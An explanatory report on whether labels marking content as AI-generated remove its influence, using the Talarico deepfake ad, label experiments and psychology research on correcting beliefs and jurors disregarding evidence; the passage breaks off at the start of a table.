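# Do disclosure labels on AI-generated content neutralize its influence?

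## What is an AI disclosure label, and what would it mean to neutralize influence?

An AI disclosure label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered a piece of content, or that a person is dealing with an AI. Such labels appear on videos, images, articles, political advertisements and chatbots, and lawmakers increasingly require them. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the EU's AI Act would require clear labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fabrications of real people or events) and some other material from 2 August 2026. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that 28 US states had passed laws on AI in political ads by March 2026, most of them requiring disclosure rather than banning the practice. These rules often rest on the assumption that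 people who know a message's origin can discount it.

One ad from that month shows what the assumption involves. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of the Republicans in the US Senate, released an 85-second online ad against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas. A deepfake of Talarico looks into the camera and reads out old tweets. The tweets are real, as Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* for CNN, but there is no evidence that Talarico ever made the admiring remarks the deepfake adds between them, such as "oh, this one is so touching." The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for almost the whole ad, in small and mostly faint type. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, did not notice them when he first watched it.

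Suppose a Texan voter notices the label and now knows that Talarico never recorded this video. The label has neutralized the ad's influence on her if she thinks of him just as she would have without watching it. The question of whether a label does this comes up often. By late October 2026, observers had identified more than 200 AI-made commercials in the midterm campaign, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

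### Labels, watermarks and provenance

People debating AI labeling often confuse disclosure labels, watermarks and provenance. A disclosure label is meant for people. A watermark is a signal hidden in AI output that software can detect but people usually cannot. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. For example, it might show that a camera took a photograph on a certain day and that someone later used an AI tool to replace the sky.

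Everyday usage doesn't always separate labels from watermarks. WBAA (2025), a public radio station, reported on an earlier ad by the same committee that included fabricated footage of Senator Chuck Schumer. The station used "watermark" for a transparent logo and the words "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the picture. Those words are a label in the strict sense because viewers can read them. YouTube added a second label to the video, headed "Altered or synthetic content."

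The distinction matters because a disclosure can affect people's judgment only if it reaches them. Even if a platform's software detects a watermark perfectly, viewers learn nothing from it until the platform shows them a notice. They also learn nothing from a provenance record that nobody opens or a disclosure law that nobody obeys. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a video for Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor of New York, with AI-generated images of his opponent Kathy Hochul and of Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Small text names the campaign that paid for the video. New York law also requires the video to disclose its use of AI, but nothing in the video mentions AI.

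Labels also differ in what they convey. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish process-based labels, which describe how the content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. "AI GENERATED" is a process-based label, so viewers must work out for themselves what, if anything, it implies about Talarico.

### What a label might change

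A label could affect the Texan voter in four ways. It could change whether she recognizes that AI was involved, what she thinks of the source (the committee that paid for the ad), what she believes and feels about the subject (Talarico), and how she behaves, including whether she shares the video and how she votes.

Recognizing that content is AI-generated does not necessarily lead to distrust, distrust to a corrected judgment, or a corrected judgment to different behavior. Sometimes a label does not even improve recognition, because people already know they are dealing with AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98–99% of participants said they had been talking with an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. In other cases a label changes recognition and little else. The experiment in Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content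 May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) found that labeling a policy message significantly affected who people thought had written it, but not their support for the policy, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

A label can also change people's opinion of a source without changing the source's influence on them, as in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Belief and behavior can differ too, since people share things because they are funny or personally relevant as well as because they think them true. Wittenberg and colleagues therefore measured the two separately, and *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) distinguishes perceived accuracy from broader effects. A claim that a label "worked" is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome the researchers measured. Here, neutralization concerns people's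 judgment about the content's subject.

### Measuring the influence that remains

To say how much influence a label removes, one needs three numbers. Let C be the average judgment of people who never saw the content, U the judgment of people who saw it without a label, and L the judgment of people who saw it with one. The residual influence is the share of the unlabeled content's effect that survives the label:

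R = (L − C) / (U − C)

In an invented example, researchers ask people how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a certain politician took a bribe. People who haven't seen anything about it answer 20 on average. Those who have watched a fake video of the bribe answer 60, and those who have watched the same video with a label answer 40. The video raises the average by 60 − 20 = 40 points without the label and by 40 − 20 = 20 points with it, so R = 20/40, or 50%. An R of zero would mean that the label had neutralized the video, and an R of 100% that it had made no difference. R can also fall outside this range. If the labeled group answered 70, R would be 125%, and the label would have backfired. If they answered 10, R would be −25%, and they would have overcorrected, rating the bribe less likely than people who never saw the video did.

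The ratio has two weaknesses. An R of 50% could mean that everyone discounted half of what they saw, or that half the viewers discounted everything and the other half nothing, and these two cases would need different remedies. R is also unstable when the unlabeled content has little effect. If the fake video had moved people by only 2 points, an error of one point in L would shift R by 50 percentage points. A good test of a label therefore needs content that persuades people when it is unlabeled.

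Comparing L with U tests whether the label helps at all, and comparing L with C tests whether it works completely. In the bribery example, both gaps are 20 points, so the label helps but does not fully neutralize the influence. Studies of corrected misinformation often find this pattern. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarizes the general finding that a correction typically reduces reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never encountered it.

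Many experiments include only one of the comparisons. In a labeling experiment, the "control" group has often seen the content without a label, which makes it U, not C. Such an experiment can show that a label reduces the content's influence, but not that it neutralizes it, unless the researchers also asked for people's views beforehand and use those answers in place of C.

Averaging these comparisons together can hide a label's effect, as a recent dispute shows. Chan and Albarracín had combined the results of many experiments on correcting false claims about science and concluded that such attempts were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this null result came from pooling two different effects. Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*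 that they gave the persistence effect (L against C) a negative sign and averaged it with the correction effect (L against U), so a result of zero meant as much correction as persistence. In the bribery example, this method would average +20 and −20 to zero, even though the label removed half of the video's influence.

Chan and Albarracin defend the pooling partly on practical grounds, since only 28% of the experiments they reviewed reported both effects, and they never held that corrections do nothing. The correction effect on its own was 0.39 standard deviations, well clear of zero. Their pooled figure is a defensible answer to the question whether correction beats persistence. As an answer to the question whether corrections help, it is badly misleading, and some later papers read it that way. (How many is itself in dispute.)

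### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a labeled and an unlabeled group do not differ significantly, that does not show that the label had no effect, because the study may have been too small or its data too noisy to detect one.

*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* reports an experiment with all three groups. False material raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points over a placebo group, and by 8.4 points among people whom the researchers debriefed before measuring their hesitancy, so R is about 59%. The 5.9-point difference between the two exposed groups was not significant. Its standard error was 3.6 points, so the data are consistent with the debriefing having no effect and also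 with it removing about 13 of the 14.3 points. However, the debriefing did not neutralize the material, because the remaining 8.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, are clearly more than zero.

An equivalence test can support a claim of no effect, or at least none large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure for psychologists. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before they see the data, and this gives them a lower and an upper bound around zero. They then run two tests, one against the hypothesis that the true effect is at or below the lower bound, and one against the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound. If they reject both hypotheses, they can conclude that the effect is too small to matter by the standard they set. At the customary 5% level, they reject both when the 90% confidence interval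 lies entirely between the bounds, which they can check on a graph.

An equivalence test combined with an ordinary significance test can lead to four conclusions about a label. Its effect may be detectable and possibly large enough to matter, detectable but too small to matter, practically equivalent to zero, or undetermined. Small studies often leave the effect undetermined. Lakens calculates that an experiment with 100 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than about 0.4 standard deviations. The same chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,713 people per group.

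The conclusion then depends on the bounds. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, note that no universal rule exists for choosing them and urge researchers to state and justify their choice. In their chatbot experiment, for example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set bounds of ±3.7 points on a 100-point scale. The effect of their AI label had a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside those bounds. But the unlabeled chatbot had moved people by only 12.6 points, so a label that removed a quarter of its influence could also have been judged equivalent to no label. The interval is more informative than the test's verdict, because even its lower end would mean that the label removed less than a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

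The claim that a label neutralizes the content is also a claim of no difference, in this case between L and C, so a small study that fails to find a difference does not show that the label neutralizes the content.

### When is neutralization the right goal?

Whether R = 0 is the right target depends on the content, but it is for fabricated recordings. A genuine video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence because the bribe produced the images. The maker of a fabricated video could have produced it just as easily if the politician had been honest, so the video gives no reason to believe in the bribe, and any influence it keeps over a viewer's factual beliefs is an error.

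Factual belief may also be too narrow a target. Harris (*Video on demand*, 2021) argues that the power of video as evidence depends on its source as well as its content, so audiences can protect themselves by being careful about whom they trust. But he adds that a deepfake nobody believes is real can still leave psychological associations with the person it depicts. A viewer might answer every factual question as if she had never seen the bribery video and still feel slightly uneasy at the politician's name. A study that measured only whether viewers believed the bribe happened would not detect that unease.

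Arguments are different because readers can weigh the reasons for themselves, and a sound argument stays sound whoever wrote it. In the Stanford HAI experiment, for example, one topic was whether colleges should pay their athletes, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the AI-written messages by hand. A label that erased the effect of a sound message would have misled readers by leading them to dismiss good reasons. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites evidence of this risk from earlier work, in which labels on AI-generated images made people more skeptical of the true claims that the images illustrated.

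Most real arguments, however, also rely on facts that the reader cannot check on the spot, so the author's reliability matters. If a language model is more likely than a human expert to invent a statistic, a reader who learns that a model wrote the text has good reason to trust its statistics less. How much less depends on the model and on what she would otherwise have assumed about the author. The right R for such a text is probably between zero and 100%, but an experiment that measures only R cannot determine what it should be.

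The tweets in the Talarico ad are real, and voters may fairly judge him by them, but the performance and the added remarks are fabricated. A label that left voters as if they had never seen the ad would remove true information along with false. A fairer baseline, and the one C should stand for here, is the judgment of someone who has read the same tweets as plain text. Farid told Dale that seeing the candidate read the tweets "lands differently," and the label would have to remove that difference. A source close to the committee maintained that the ad had merely visualized Talarico's own words. An experiment could test that claim, at least for the tweets, by giving one group the video and another the text.

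## Why is information hard to disregard once it has been taken in?

A label gives viewers a fact about what they are watching, but they still have to adjust their own judgment. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke defined mental contamination as an unwanted influence on a judgment, caused by mental processes that a person is unaware of or cannot control. To remove it, they argued, the person must notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them.

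### How each step can fail

In the bribery example, suppose the fake video raised one viewer's estimate of the politician's guilt from 20 to 60. If she overlooks the label, or reads it without suspecting that the video affected her, her estimate stays at 60. It also stays there if she recognizes the influence but doesn't want to correct for it, perhaps because she dislikes the politician and thinks he deserves the suspicion. A larger label might help if she doesn't realize the video influenced her, but not if she doesn't want to correct for it.

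If she does want to correct her judgment, she has to guess how far the video moved her, because she cannot observe what she would have thought without it. If she guesses 20 points, she lowers her answer to 40, which is not enough. A guess of 55 points would take her down to 5, which is too far, and she would then trust the politician more than if the video had never been made. She could also adjust in the wrong direction. If she believes the fake made her feel sorry for him and therefore too lenient, she will raise her answer, perhaps to 70, and make the error worse.

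Even a viewer who knows that the right correction is 40 points may be unable to apply it to all her reactions. She can write "20" on a questionnaire, but she cannot stop feeling uneasy when she sees the politician's face just by deciding to, and the unease may still affect her vote.

Wilson and Brekke found a similar range of outcomes in the experiments they reviewed. Making people aware of a possible bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing (quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias*, 2010). Their account can explain why the results varied so much, but it can also explain almost any result after the fact, so researchers have to test each of its steps separately.

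*The smell of bias* describes three studies, with 333 undergraduates, of when people correct for bias in their judgments. Participants who were told that the context was biasing their judgments corrected for it in every condition. Those who were told to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them did so when the source of bias was obvious but not when it was subtle.

Noticing that information has influenced you is not always enough to remove its influence, however. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026) reports five online experiments in which 140 people guessed whether a hidden color was red or blue. Six sources each predicted a color, and a percentage above each prediction gave the probability that it was correct. A prediction marked 50% is no better than a coin toss, so participants would do best to ignore it. They leaned toward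 its color anyway, as if it were 54–62% reliable. The exact figures depend on an assumption in the researchers' model, but the direction of the bias does not. In the two experiments that asked participants to rate how much a source had influenced them, they could report the influence of the 50% sources. Nobody had a reason to prefer red to blue, so a lack of motivation to ignore these sources is an unlikely explanation. The effect on accuracy was modest, since people with a stronger bias were clearly less accurate in only one of the five experiments.

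Correction is harder still when people cannot tell which of their beliefs came from the source they are trying to disregard. In *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) ran eight experiments on people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that they would have predicted it. They concluded that confusion about sources determines whether people succeed in disregarding what they have learned. Similarly, in research on prejudice, people need motivation, awareness and skill to regulate their own biases successfully, according to *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*.

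### Correcting for an influence that was never there

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the third step into the flexible correction model. People cannot measure an influence on their own judgment, so they correct for it using an informal theory of how it works. If they overestimate the influence, they overcorrect. In priming experiments, people who have been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realize that something arbitrary made them think about kindness, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the prime.

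Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested the model on persuasion. In their first experiment, 120 Ohio State University students read a speech that used either strong or weak arguments for compulsory final exams. The speaker had either praised or disparaged Ohio State's students. Students tended to favor the exams more when they liked the speaker. When the researchers told students not to let their opinion of him influence their ratings, this difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. The instruction did not change how much more persuasive strong arguments were than weak ones, which suggests that correcting for a bias is separate from reading carefully.

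In the second experiment, some students were told that the exams might start the following year, which led them to read carefully. Their support averaged 9.0 when they liked the speaker and 8.4 when they did not, on a scale from −16 to 16, so his likability made almost no difference and there was practically no bias to remove. The instruction to set aside personal feelings still had much the same effect on them as on distracted readers, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive. Across both kinds of reader, support after the instruction averaged 11.6 for the disliked speaker and 9.3 for the liked one. With only 56 students in eight groups, the size of this reversal is very uncertain.

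People can fail to disregard information because they aren't motivated to try, as a chance event during the same experiment illustrates. Partway through, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State. Petty and his colleagues separately analyzed the students who took part after the game. These students reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on their views of the exams.

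### Does understanding begin with belief?

Wilson and Brekke's steps describe how people undo an influence. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist then at the University of Texas, proposed that there is always something to undo because people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, drew this idea from Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. They compare the mind to a library that tags fiction but not nonfiction, so a new novel that is still untagged looks like a factual book. If the mind works this way, disbelief takes an extra step, and people who are interrupted before completing it will continue to believe a false claim.

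In their first experiment, 35 students read invented definitions of supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor." On most trials, the word "true" or "false" appeared shortly afterward. Sometimes a tone sounded just after that word, and students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false definitions when no tone had interrupted them but only 35% when one had. For true definitions the figures were 55% and 58%, so the interruption made students worse only at identifying false definitions. A tendency to guess "true" does not easily explain this, because when students mistook a new definition for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true.

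The second experiment tested whether advance warning helps. Students watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each one, whether the man's happiness was genuine. When interrupted, students correctly identified only 35% of the false smiles, down from 65%, and their accuracy fell whether the word "false" came before or after the face. Gilbert and colleagues inferred that people may be unable to prepare themselves to disbelieve. But they had usable data from only 18 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of early warning.

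A follow-up, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), tested judgment rather than memory. Participants read crime reports in which red type marked the false statements, and then recommended prison terms. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers, which distracted them from the reports. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when the statements made it look worse. For undistracted readers, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years. Full attention therefore seemed to remove most of the false statements' influence.

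Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this benefit of attention. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) repeated the crime-report experiment in French. They first used recordings in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, then used green and red text. Participants knew from the start which voice or color meant "false," but the false statements still affected their judgments, about equally whether or not they were distracted. Among undistracted participants, judgments differed by 0.57 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.00 in the second, depending on whether the false statements aggravated or excused the crime. A further experiment suggested that the bias is weaker when people read separate statements in a list than when true and false statements form a single story.

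Other evidence counts against the claim that belief always comes first. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann reported in 2009 that readers who already had the relevant knowledge could reject false statements quickly, even while distracted. Gilbert had deliberately used nonsense words so that students could not draw on such knowledge. Pantazi and colleagues also point out that people can mistake a statement's familiarity for truth, which could explain their results even if people did not initially believe the statements. The experiments show that clearly telling people a statement is false often fails to cancel its effect, but they don't show whether Spinoza was right about the reason.

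### The gap that a retraction leaves

In Gilbert's experiments, people learned that a statement was false within seconds of reading it. Research on the continued influence effect examines what happens when people build on a claim before learning that it is wrong. In Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's classic 1994 experiment, participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet was empty. When participants were then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mentioned the flammable materials. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that such influence can persist in people who demonstrably remember the correction, and in people who were warned beforehand that misinformation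 tends to persist.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, a connected account of what caused what. The flammable materials explain the fire and the explosions. If the closet was empty, the account no longer explains them, and people may prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied on the false cause much less when the correction also offered another cause, such as evidence of arson. Mental models would also explain why correcting the original claim may not be enough. A reader who has concluded from the flammable materials that the owner was negligent may keep that conclusion after she stops believing the materials were there.

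Besides this failure to integrate the correction, *You don't have to tell a story!* describes a second explanation, selective retrieval, in which people have stored both the claim and its correction but a question about the fire brings only the claim to mind. A theory described in *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* holds that people encode information whether or not it is correct, that later cues reactivate it whether or not it is relevant, and that the correction has to compete with it. The two explanations are compatible. A replacement cause would both fill the gap in people's account of the fire and give them something else to recall.

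Two meta-analyses found that misinformation keeps some influence after it is corrected, but their estimates of how much differ widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and Albarracín, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Misinformation moved people by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, and corrections moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33. A gap of 0.75 to 1.06 remained between people who had received a correction and people who had never encountered the claim. This suggests that very roughly 25–45% of the original effect remained, though the averages do not all rest on the same comparisons. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) covered 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05, or about a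 tenth of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant.

Corrections clearly help on average but probably leave some of the false claim's influence in place, and estimates of how much remains differ severalfold. The choice of experiments is a likely reason. In a fictional report about a warehouse, participants know only what the researchers tell them, so a false claim can have a very large effect. On real topics, they already have opinions, so neither the claim nor the correction can change their views as much.

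How much influence remains after a correction also depends on how strong it was to begin with. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation by similar amounts, but negative misinformation had a larger initial effect and kept some of it. The same reduction can therefore neutralize weaker content but not stronger content.

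### Suppression, resistance and forgetting

The mechanisms so far explain why a correction might do too little or too much. Two others explain how trying to remove an influence could strengthen it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) identifies them as the most popular explanations of why jurors use evidence that a judge has told them to disregard.

The first explanation is Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. In a 1987 experiment, Wegner and three colleagues asked students to spend five minutes trying not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. The students rang it more than once a minute on average. Wegner later proposed that such failures occur because suppression involves two processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about. The other is a check for the unwanted thought, which takes little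 effort but keeps the thought easily available. When people are tired or busy, the search weakens while the checking continues, so the unwanted thought comes to mind more often.

The second is reactance, people's motivation to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away. When an authority orders a person to ignore a message, she may give it more weight to show, if only to herself, that she decides what to think. Reactance requires no failure of memory or attention. More time and concentration should help with ironic processes, in which a person struggles to suppress a thought, but they may only give a resentful person more opportunity to resist.

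A message's influence can grow over time even if nobody repeats it, which is called the sleeper effect. In the 1940s, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield studied American soldiers who had watched an army film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the film had changed the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. One explanation is that people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, but later remember the message better than the reason to discount it, or stop connecting the two.

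For decades researchers disagreed about whether the sleeper effect was real, because many experiments failed to produce it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that it appears only when both the message and the reason to discount it have a strong initial impact. A message that people never took seriously has no influence to regain. The rise in persuasion is larger when people learn the reason after the message and have the ability or motivation to think about what they read.

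### What the mechanisms predict about AI labels

Gilbert's account predicts that a label will work when viewers have enough attention to reject what they have just understood, and fail when they are scrolling quickly. It also predicts that showing the label before the video will not help much, and it gives no reason to expect a label to backfire. However, the notices in these experiments identified statements as false, whereas the label on the Talarico ad leaves voters to work out what is false. The results of Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the ad would keep some influence even if a notice marked exactly which remarks are fabricated, because it combines true and false material in one performance.

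According to the mental-model explanation, a label's success depends on what the content was explaining. Suppose the politician in the bribery video has just resigned without giving a reason. A label that says only that the video is AI-generated removes the viewer's explanation without replacing it, so she may still suspect a bribe. A notice that also gave the real reason should do better. An argument about whether colleges should pay their athletes doesn't explain an event, so the mental-model explanation predicts little in that case.

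According to the flexible correction model, labels should help people who want to be accurate and have a realistic idea of how strongly the content affected them. Labels should do little for partisans who are glad to think worse of the politician being targeted. Viewers are most likely to overcorrect when a video has barely moved them but they assume that deepfakes are powerful. A clumsy fake with a prominent label might then leave its target better off than if nobody had made it.

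Overcorrection would be a different kind of backfire because it makes R negative, whereas reactance and ironic processes would push R above 100%. In an experiment that compares only labeled and unlabeled viewers, overcorrection would look like an unusually effective label. The risk of reactance should depend on the label's wording and who issues it. A plain statement that AI made the video gives viewers little to resist, but an instruction to ignore the video might provoke them. The same instruction could trigger ironic processes in viewers who are busy with something else.

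If the sleeper effect applies, a label could work well when people first watch a video but become much less effective over the following weeks, especially if the video is compelling and the label comes at the end. A label at the start should remain more effective. Researchers who question viewers only immediately after the video would miss this decline and overestimate how effective the label will be on election day.

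Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found that warning people about a deepfake accusation only partly reduced its influence right after viewing. This result cannot distinguish between most of these mechanisms, because undercorrection, initial belief and a missing explanation would each predict it. To separate them, researchers would have to vary how much attention viewers can give, or give some viewers another explanation of what happened.

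## Do jurors disregard evidence when a judge tells them to?

Trials depend on people's ability to disregard what they have heard, and psychologists have tested that ability in mock jurors since the 1950s. Inadmissible evidence is information that a court may not legally use to reach its decision. Jurors sometimes hear it anyway, for instance when a witness lets slip that the defendant has been to prison. The judge can then declare a mistrial, but courts are reluctant to because of the cost. Usually the judge gives an instruction to disregard, which tells jurors to ignore the evidence altogether. A limiting instruction instead lets them use evidence for one purpose but not another. It might let them consider an old conviction when deciding whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not when deciding whether he is the sort of person who would commit the crime.

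*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) divides the rules that exclude relevant evidence into two groups. Some aim at accuracy and keep out evidence that could confuse or mislead. Others exclude even true evidence to protect something else, such as the confidentiality of conversations between clients and lawyers. A juror who wants to reach the right verdict therefore has her own reason to ignore an unreliable rumor, but not a genuine confession that the police recorded without a warrant.

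Courts presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence, but few lawyers believe they do. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson called the idea "unmitigated fiction," and another court compared the task to not smelling a skunk thrown into the jury box. The Supreme Court does not trust instructions to make jurors ignore an inadmissible confession. Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), collects these remarks and argues that their pessimism is largely mistaken.

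### How much influence remains?

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), the largest review of the experiments, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. Jurors gave extra weight to evidence that the judge allowed over a lawyer's objection.

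*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) reports experiments with 1,432 Americans that allow an estimate of how much of the effect remains after jurors are told to disregard evidence. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence on whether a man had stolen $5,200 from his employer's safe. The researchers had chosen a case that could go either way. Some participants also heard about an illegal wiretap in which the man admitted the theft, and some of these then learned that the judge had told them to disregard it.

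The published odds imply that about 56% of participants convicted the man without the wiretap, 94% with it, and 82% with both the wiretap and the instruction. R is therefore about 69%. The instruction clearly reduced the wiretap's influence but did not neutralize it. The groups took part in different waves of the study, so these figures are less exact than those from a single randomized comparison.

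The same researchers originally planned to study prior convictions, which American law treats as dangerously prejudicial. They tried five versions, varying who mentioned the man's record and how closely it resembled the theft, but none significantly increased convictions. They therefore could not test whether an instruction to disregard the record would remove its effect.

Instructions can also backfire. In an early University of Chicago Jury Project experiment, described by Wistrich and colleagues, 30 mock juries decided how much a driver should pay for a car accident. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned he was uninsured, $37,000 when they learned he was insured, and $46,000 when the judge also told them to disregard his insurance. With the uninsured case as the baseline, R is 13/4, or 325%. This ratio is unstable because insurance raised awards by only $4,000 without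 the instruction, and the baseline juries were told that the driver was uninsured rather than told nothing about insurance. The experiment is better evidence that an instruction can draw attention to something than of how often this happens.

### The case against pessimism

Sklansky argues that judges ask jurors only to avoid using the evidence, not to forget it, which nobody can do on command. He says judges themselves routinely disregard facts when they apply rules that make some facts relevant and others irrelevant, and that law would be impossible if people couldn't do this. He also argues that an instruction can be good enough without working perfectly, if the remaining errors add little to those already in jury trials. An R of 20% might satisfy him, although it would not count as neutralization.

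Sklansky applies the same reasoning to the idea that jurors fit evidence into a story, which resembles the mental-model explanation for the continued influence effect. Skeptics infer that jurors cannot remove a piece of evidence once the story is complete. He replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to revise them when the judge strikes something out. This is a fair reply to the claim that jurors cannot disregard evidence, but it doesn't show that they do it well.

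In some of the 33 published mock-juror studies that Sklansky lists, jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence. In others they did not, and in a few the instruction backfired. The outcome sometimes depended on the seriousness of the charge, the jurors' personalities or how strongly the judge emphasized the instruction. Researchers almost never replicated a specific result.

In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), 288 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. According to Sklansky, they followed the instruction to disregard evidence that favored the prosecution, but not the instruction to disregard evidence that favored the defense. Wistrich and colleagues, however, cite the same study as finding that neither instruction had an effect. Both summaries would be right if the evidence for the prosecution hadn't influenced the jurors in the first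 place, because they would then seem to disregard it whether or not they were told to.

Some later papers have also misreported results that favor instructions. In both the rape case and the theft case used in a London School of Economics study, a prior conviction made jurors more likely to convict only if it was for a similar offense, and an instruction to disregard the conviction removed the effect completely. Sklansky found later papers reporting that the instruction had worked only in the rape case, had worked slightly, or had not worked at all.

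Some of Sklansky's criticisms of the experiments' design matter more for AI labels than others. One is that many studies compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction (L) only with jurors who heard neither (C), omitting jurors who heard the evidence without the instruction (U). Sklansky is right that these studies cannot show whether an instruction helps, but they can still show that it fails to neutralize the evidence.

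He also objects that some of the instructions were too weak to be a fair test. In one study, jurors in a bank robbery case could use the defendant's record "only to the extent it helps in determining the identity" of the robber. A juror could obey this instruction and still reason that a man with a record probably did it. In another, the judge excluded what a police officer had seen because his stakeout did not "legally extend" to it, a reason that would make little sense to most people. Jurors' failure to disregard evidence in these studies is weak evidence of how they respond to a clear instruction with a sensible reason.

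Other researchers wrongly took the lack of a significant difference as proof that an instruction had no effect. Sklansky suspects that selective publication made instructions look even less effective, since researchers who expect them to fail may be more likely to publish failures. But the usual preference for significant results could bias the literature in either direction, because a significant difference from C counts against the instruction, while one from U usually counts in its favor.

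His most important criticism is probably that most mock jurors reach their verdicts alone, whereas real jurors have to justify their reasoning to one another. When mock jurors do deliberate and one of them brings up inadmissible evidence, the others often remind them to set it aside. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer found in 1994 that an instruction to disregard evidence seemed wholly effective for jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who did not. However, Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment from the 1970s in which deliberation increased the effect of inadmissible evidence.

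In Kerwin and Shaffer's study, the instruction changed the deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their personal beliefs about the case. That may be enough for a court, which needs only a proper verdict, but not for a label that is supposed to change what people think.

Sklansky makes a strong case that instructions to disregard evidence often help, and the results of Engel and colleagues support him. His case is largely compatible with the conclusion of Steblay and colleagues that instructions do not eliminate the influence of the evidence, since he describes the instructions as working "imperfectly."

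### Why the reason matters

An experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, published in 1997, shows how much an instruction's success can depend on the judge's reason for it. They gave students a summary of a weak case against a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbor. Some students also read about a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself. The judge excluded the recording for one group because the police had made it without a warrant, and for another because the sound was too poor for anyone to tell what the defendant had said.

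Most students who read that the recording was illegal seem to have used it anyway, while those who read that it was inaudible convicted no more often than students who had never heard of it. Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt found a similar pattern outside the courtroom. Students heard something unpleasant about a teaching assistant and later rated how nice she was on a ten-point scale. Some learned that the speaker should not have told them, and others that the speaker had confused her with someone else. The table compares these results with those of Engel and colleagues, who tried several wordings.

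| Study and reason for disregarding | No exposure (C) | Exposure alone (U) | Exposure and instruction (L) | Residual influence (R) |
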